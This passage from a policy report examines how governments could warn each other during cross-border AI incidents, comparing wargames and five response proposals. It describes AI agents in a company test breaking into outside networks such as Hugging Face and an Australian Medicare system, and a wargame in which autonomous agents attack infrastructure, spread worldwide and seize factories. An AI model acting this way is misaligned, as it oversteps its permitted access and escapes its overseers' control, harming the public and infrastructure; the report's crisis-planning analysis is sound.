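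The duty does not extend to accidents with nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily, so they did not have to negotiate over their secrets. An AI agreement could similarly begin with commercial models and rely on a promise of voluntary reporting for military ones, although a victim could not tell at first which kind was involved.

The convention has no penalty for failing to notify other countries, and at least one country has probably ignored it. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no country has accepted responsibility.

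Silence worked poorly in both cases because radiation crosses borders and leaves evidence of where it came from. Agents on rented servers leave much less evidence. In the Medicare case, Australia did not know about the break-in until OpenAI wrote to it. A government that expected to remain undetected for twelve weeks would be more tempted to stay silent than the Soviet Union was, and China's delays in reporting disease outbreaks suggest that a legal duty to warn would not always overcome that temptation.

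### How an accident could look like an attack

Suppose A in the four-country example is the United States and D is China. At hour 1, Chinese responders see intruders using stolen passwords to move through several hospitals' networks at once, from servers in two other countries. State hackers work in much the same way, and rent servers abroad to hide their location. Nothing at the hospitals shows whether anyone ordered the attack.

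By about hour 6, the traffic leads to an American company, which might make Chinese officials think a deliberate attack is more likely. An honest explanation from an American official might not reassure them, because OpenAI's July test of its agents' hacking ability would sound like a weapons test.

American officials could make the same mistake about China. Bessent said in November that people were already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyber attacks. If agents running on a Chinese model got into an American power company, many in Washington would assume that the Chinese government had sent them, even though anyone could have downloaded the model.

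The mistake becomes more dangerous if the victim's government acts on it. China might break into the servers to stop the agents, or disrupt American networks in retaliation. If the American government did not yet know about the hospitals, it would think the Chinese action was an unprovoked attack, and it could respond before the company had finished reading its logs.

An early message could prevent this, but only if the recipient believed it. A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to blame runaway agents. The sender would therefore need to include facts that the recipient could check, such as the internet addresses the agents were using and the time at which the company would halt them. If the activity then stopped on schedule, the recipient would know that the sender could control the agents, but not whether the sender had launched them on purpose.

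The hardest exchange would come before hour 6. If China asked at hour 1 whether the agents were American, Washington would not know, and saying so would sound evasive after years of mutual accusations. A promise to ask the main developers and call back within an hour would be more convincing, particularly if the two duty officers had spoken before.

### Reasons for silence and reasons to speak

To explain how agents escaped, a government may have to describe the flaw they used, and the other side could exploit that flaw before the company repaired it. The warning may also reveal that a secret model exists and roughly how capable it is. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Officials who believe that will be reluctant to tell China about their best unreleased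 model.

The case for dialogue can increase this suspicion. Chow reports that former American officials favour the AI talks partly because they offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Although this argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, Chinese officials can also read it.

The sender also invites blame. The other government could publish the warning, restrict the company's products or demand compensation.

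The risk that the victim will retaliate is a reason to send a warning. It should outweigh the other considerations if the victim is likely to notice the attack and trace it to the right country but misunderstand the motive. The sender can also get help in return. In the example, Chinese responders could supply the addresses and stolen credentials they had found, which the American company could use to search for other agents.

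A first message limited to what responders need would protect most secrets, even if it also stated that the government had not ordered the activity. It could omit the model's name and how it works, although the recipient might infer some of the model's abilities from the damage. If the governments agreed beforehand that a first message could be this short, officials would have less reason to withhold it.

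### Useful or symbolic?

Supporters of the channel mostly value the regular contact it could bring. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, said in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. History supports them. Staff used the 1963 hotline every hour, but in 2001 American officials had to search for someone willing to speak.

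Sceptics can point out that the governments have committed to little. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes Xi's visit as "marked more by pomp than substance" and notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together.

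That disagreement is less damaging to the channel than it looks, because a hotline doesn't require either side to slow down or accept the other's rules. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963 while agreeing on very little. The missing details are a better reason for doubt. Until each government names an office that answers at night, the channel would offer D little more than the inbox in C.

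Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they name the two offices and start exchanging test messages, they will have done what made the 1963 hotline dependable. Even then, no one will know whether either country would use the channel to admit an embarrassing accident until one happens.

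## What have exercises shown, and what has been proposed?

Since 2025, several organisations have run simulated AI crises with current and former officials. The participants often did not know who was attacking, what they could switch off or how to organise help from abroad. Most of the five main proposals would help governments reach each other faster. Only one deals mainly with what happens inside a company, although OpenAI accounted for most of the time lost in the 2026 break-ins.

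### RAND's attack with no known author

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of Robot Insurgency, a game that RAND ran four times in 2025 with 50 players in all. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a cabinet-level group that advises the American president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

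In the first turn, a cyber attack has struck driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody can say who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

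All four groups spent part of the first turn discussing who was to blame, because the answer would determine what they did about China.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
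| AI agents acting on their own | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

The players saw that the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. But they found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. In the four-country example, D's decision to block traffic to its hospitals is a measure of the same kind.

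The players had more trouble with shutdowns. Every group wanted to switch off the machines most at risk, but they did not know which ones those were or whether the government could switch them off. They had no better list, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also realised that foreign companies had made many of the robots, so a shutdown would need help from abroad. Fear of further attacks made them more willing to accept disruptive measures.

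In the second turn, all the groups wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which are not a reliable solution, according to a separate RAND assessment. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that any response would depend on. In two groups, players discussed what to ask of the public. Some thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that citizens would wreck equipment needed for the response.

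All four groups said it would help to have a back channel to China before such a crisis. The channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could become one.

### Exercises in Washington and Europe

*Responding to the Unknown* (2025), by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes a simulation the institute held in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. At first they had only ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and a possible Chinese breakthrough to artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at every intellectual task.

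The teams struggled to verify the intelligence and to decide how strong a response would be proportionate and legal. The United States has a national plan for cyber incidents, although many officials do not know it well, so one participant, Peter Huang, overstated the problem when he said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events. The institute concluded that current crisis response methods may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. It published no decisions or timings from the session, so this conclusion rests mainly on the participants' impressions.

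The three European exercises that Shamir and colleagues reported in July 2026 came closer to testing serving governments. RAND Europe ran them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers whose government had publicly backed and funded a fictional AI model, FlowGPT. In the scenario, criminals were using the model for large-scale cyber attacks.

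The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also found it hard to act against FlowGPT's developer, because doing so meant damaging a national asset and admitting that the government had failed to supervise a company it had funded. This supports the worry that A, the developer's home country, would be too lenient with its own company.

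In the second turn, a rival model appeared with the same abilities, few safeguards and openly available weights. Anyone could now run the alternative, so the officials lost any leverage they had gained over FlowGPT. They also had to consider whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with close allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. Their agencies had no basic assessment of which critical systems were most exposed, so the officials could not decide what to protect first. They concluded that specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than a general warning or silence, a finding that would help D at hour 1.

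*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an exercise in which members of the US House of Representatives weighed responses to Chinese attacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. The G7's planned drills on AI and banking may also use fairly familiar material, since *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) compares the scenarios to disasters that insurers have modelled for years. Such exercises are useful, but they may give officials little practice with AI agents that no attacker sent.

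### What a game can and cannot prove

RAND uses games to explore problems that researchers do not yet understand well enough to analyse in other ways. A game can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to act, or that nobody has the right telephone number. It cannot show how likely an attack is, how fast agents would spread, or whether the same officials would be bolder or more cautious if real patients were in danger.

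The choice of players also affects the results. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, and in one run nine of the 12 were junior analysts. The organisers mostly invited people who already worked on AI or national security. Designers influence the answers too. The scenario included military options against states suspected of the attack, which may help explain why players talked a lot about China. Players also do not have to pay for the capabilities they request, so a long list of requests is weak evidence of which ones are worth buying.

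The game's biggest gap, as a guide to a live incident, is the week between its two turns. The organisers skipped that week and then told the players who was responsible, so nobody had to work it out. The game is good evidence that attribution would change what leaders do, but it cannot show how quickly investigators could identify who was responsible.

The European finding that governments depend on developers for information is more secure, because the Medicare case bears it out.

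*Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on the American news site CyberScoop, argues that agencies need realistic, military-style exercises because checklists and plans alone do not expose their blind spots. Even a very small exercise, with no ministers and no scenario, can expose some of them. If someone had sent Services Australia's security inbox an unannounced test message in the middle of the night and timed the answer, the agency would have learned how long an urgent warning could sit there.

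### Five proposals compared

The five main proposals would each change a different part of the first day of an incident. Somani and colleagues at RAND want companies and governments to prepare for a loss of control over an AI system. Just Security proposes a rapid response network among the AI safety institutes. The Future Society has set out six pillars of shared infrastructure for cross-border incidents. Chatham House recommends drafting international agreements before a crisis. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, the legal scholar Truby proposes an emergency plan centred on the United Nations.

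The precedents for the first and third rows are the closest parallels among older systems. The other three proposals name their own.

| Proposal | Change in the first 24 hours | Precedent | Power it would need | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues: preparation for loss of control | Company staff know when to raise the alarm, and have containment measures ready | Planning for the failure of large banks | A law making reports compulsory | Staff time, and harmless tests halted by mistake |
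| Just Security: network of institutes | Institutes start passing on data about the incident, with a limit of 24 to 48 hours | Nuclear hotlines | A binding duty to share, and access to developers' data | Duty officers at research bodies |
| The Future Society: six pillars | Governments have common means of sharing information and responding | The EU's CSIRTs Network | Little if voluntary, new law if compulsory | Building and running shared systems |
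| Chatham House: agreements drafted in advance | Ministers start from a finished text | The 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases | Emergency powers at home, and other states' consent | Long negotiations about a crisis that may turn out differently |
| Truby: UN emergency plan | Every country has an office to call, and a coordinator brings governments together | Rules on epidemics, nuclear accidents and cybercrime | Agreement on triggers and on the coordinator's role | Staff on duty at all hours in nearly 200 countries |

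### Before the company tells anyone

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw what the agents were doing and let the test continue. Four of the five proposals could have done little about this, because nobody outside the company knew. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers adopt clear escalation rules and practise them regularly. A rule requiring staff to stop any test in which agents start probing the company's own network would have halted the run two weeks before the agents compromised Hugging Face.

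Such a rule would also stop many harmless tests, and the company itself would set the threshold, which a developer in a hurry has reason to set high. Somani and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that detection relies on developers' own evaluations and monitoring, with little outside checking. They want governments to protect whistleblowers and give employees a way to report concerns, but that would help only if someone at the company disagreed with the decision to carry on.

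The proposal also concerns oversight failures with "potentially catastrophic consequences". Staff who looked only for signs of catastrophe would probably have let the June test continue, so the rule has to cover much smaller failures.

In the Medicare case, better detection might have shortened the roughly 54 days before OpenAI found the break-in. Somani and colleagues ask governments to consider compulsory reporting, which could have shortened the next 29 days, when the company knew but had not told Australia. If the company had reported to an American authority, the information would still have had to reach the Australian government.

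### From one government to another

Just Security's network would help with that step. If OpenAI had told the American institute on 12 August, and the institute had passed the news on within 48 hours, Australia's AI Safety Institute would have known by 14 August, 27 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But no American law clearly required OpenAI to tell the institute anything, so the network would also need a law that requires reporting.

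The comparison with nuclear hotlines makes the proposal look stronger than it is. In 1967 the American government could explain its aircraft's movements to Moscow because it had sent the aircraft. An institute doesn't know what AI agents a company is running, and can't stop them when it finds out. The network would also include China, so American officials might hesitate to share details of a new model through it.

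The second half of Just Security's proposal may be more useful in a live incident. Governments would sign agreements that oblige them to respond to each other's warnings as far as their own laws allow, with a minimum response that every signatory could manage. For C in the four-country example, the minimum might be to acknowledge D's message and call the cloud provider. With a one-hour deadline, this would address the longest delay in the table without requiring C to take orders from anyone.

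Chatham House proposes that the institutes' network also host rapid-response teams of technical experts, similar to those WHO sends to outbreaks. In July, such a team could have helped Hugging Face analyse the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI sooner. Chatham House suggests starting with allies that already trust each other, such as the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Allies could set up a team quickly, but it would have less access if the servers were in a country outside the group.

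The Future Society makes a broader proposal. Its central claim, as quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, is that existing means of sharing and responding to cross-border AI risks "are inadequate for effective governance". Governments would also need a common understanding of when to use any shared system. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) offers criteria as a common reference point that leaves each country free to choose its own response.

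Shared infrastructure would save B from working out whom to tell, but it can only carry information that somebody supplies. The Future Society itself found at its Athens conference that giving companies good reasons to disclose incidents is difficult, and that much of the capacity to respond exists in plans but not in practice. In the Medicare case, a shared system would have carried no information about the incident until OpenAI chose to use it.

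### Finding someone who is awake

Truby wants every country to name a 24-hour contact point for AI emergencies. In the Medicare case, a duty officer could have read OpenAI's message within minutes and told national officials the same day, though the contact point would not have made OpenAI write any sooner.

His definition of an AI emergency includes events in which officials only suspect AI, which is an advantage over criteria that start with whether AI was the cause. He expects the first signs to look like an ordinary outage or security failure, as they do in D. But the definition also requires a risk of severe cross-border harm that no single country could handle, and neither of the 2026 break-ins would have met that test. The contact points would therefore have to accept messages about much smaller incidents.

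Truby also wants a named coordinator who can bring governments together, and a way to communicate by radio if people can no longer trust the internet. One of RAND's groups also worried about losing trust in the internet. Another article by Truby goes further and calls for "a single authorised channel for communication and containment", according to the summary in the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*. A single channel for official announcements could reduce confusion, but using one for containment seems dangerous because a slow or broken office would then hold everyone up. Marcus Hutchins, for example, stopped WannaCry's spread without asking any office.

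The case for using the UN is that an emergency may involve countries that belong to no common alliance, and that poorer countries need technical help. Truby also argues that extraordinary measures would have more legitimacy under UN rules. But the United States, where most of the relevant companies are based, may not take part. President Trump opposed global AI rules in November. In July, Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum for governing advanced AI. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* criticises his proposal for not mentioning the UN, but says even a US-led forum would be better than every country improvising.

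A UN network without the United States could still put D in touch with C at night, but it would help much less in finding the company. Expanding the UN's existing directory of cyber contacts would cost less than building a new one, but countries would need to list people who work at night.

### When ministers have to decide

Chatham House's model for agreements drafted in advance is the Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States led work on a draft years before enough governments were ready to accept it, and having that text made agreement quicker in 2016. But the amendment took effect only in 2019, and its negotiators knew which gases they wanted to restrict. By contrast, an AI agreement drafted in advance might assume that a developer can halt its own model, which would make the agreement useless if the crisis involved copies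 of stolen weights. Chatham House proposes writing the text in separate parts so that governments could adopt whichever ones suited the crisis.

The paper is mostly about using a crisis to create lasting rules, and drafts would help more with that than with the response on the first day. An unsigned draft obliges nobody to act at hour 6. Governments would have to sign it beforehand and agree on what activates it. In the two break-ins, the agents had finished before any government knew enough to activate anything.

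Chatham House also suggests domestic emergency powers that would take effect automatically when predefined triggers are met. A government could then demand data quickly, restrict a service temporarily and open its international channels, subject to limits set by the courts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed similar powers for the UK. Under its proposal, TIME reports, officials could compel companies to share information and restrict public access to their models in an emergency.

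With a power to demand data, Australia might have learned the details of the Medicare break-in before OpenAI's briefing on 22 September, but it would have needed some way to make an American company comply. A power to restrict public access is less useful to D, because it could stop D's residents from using the model while the agents on servers in B and C kept running. That power would matter most in A, where triggering it by mistake could also do the most damage. Officials had at least considered the June order against Anthropic's models before they sent it.

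### What needs a treaty

A few governments could start on much of this within months. They could name duty officers and exchange phone numbers, sign arrangements between their institutes, form joint expert teams and send each other test messages at night. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, but most governments could give the job to a CERT or crisis centre that is already staffed at night. Developers can write and rehearse their escalation rules without waiting for governments.

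Compulsory reporting, whistleblower protection and emergency powers need national laws. California, New York and the EU have begun to require reporting, and countries could require the same of foreign companies that do business there.

Binding duties between states need a treaty, even without a new organisation to run it. Just Security's duty to respond and Chatham House's prepared agreements would therefore both need one, although two or three willing governments could sign a short text much sooner than the whole UN could. Truby's contact points need no treaty as long as they are voluntary. A UN coordinator could also convene governments on a voluntary basis, but could not require state A to press its company or state C to shut down a server unless those states had agreed to it in advance.
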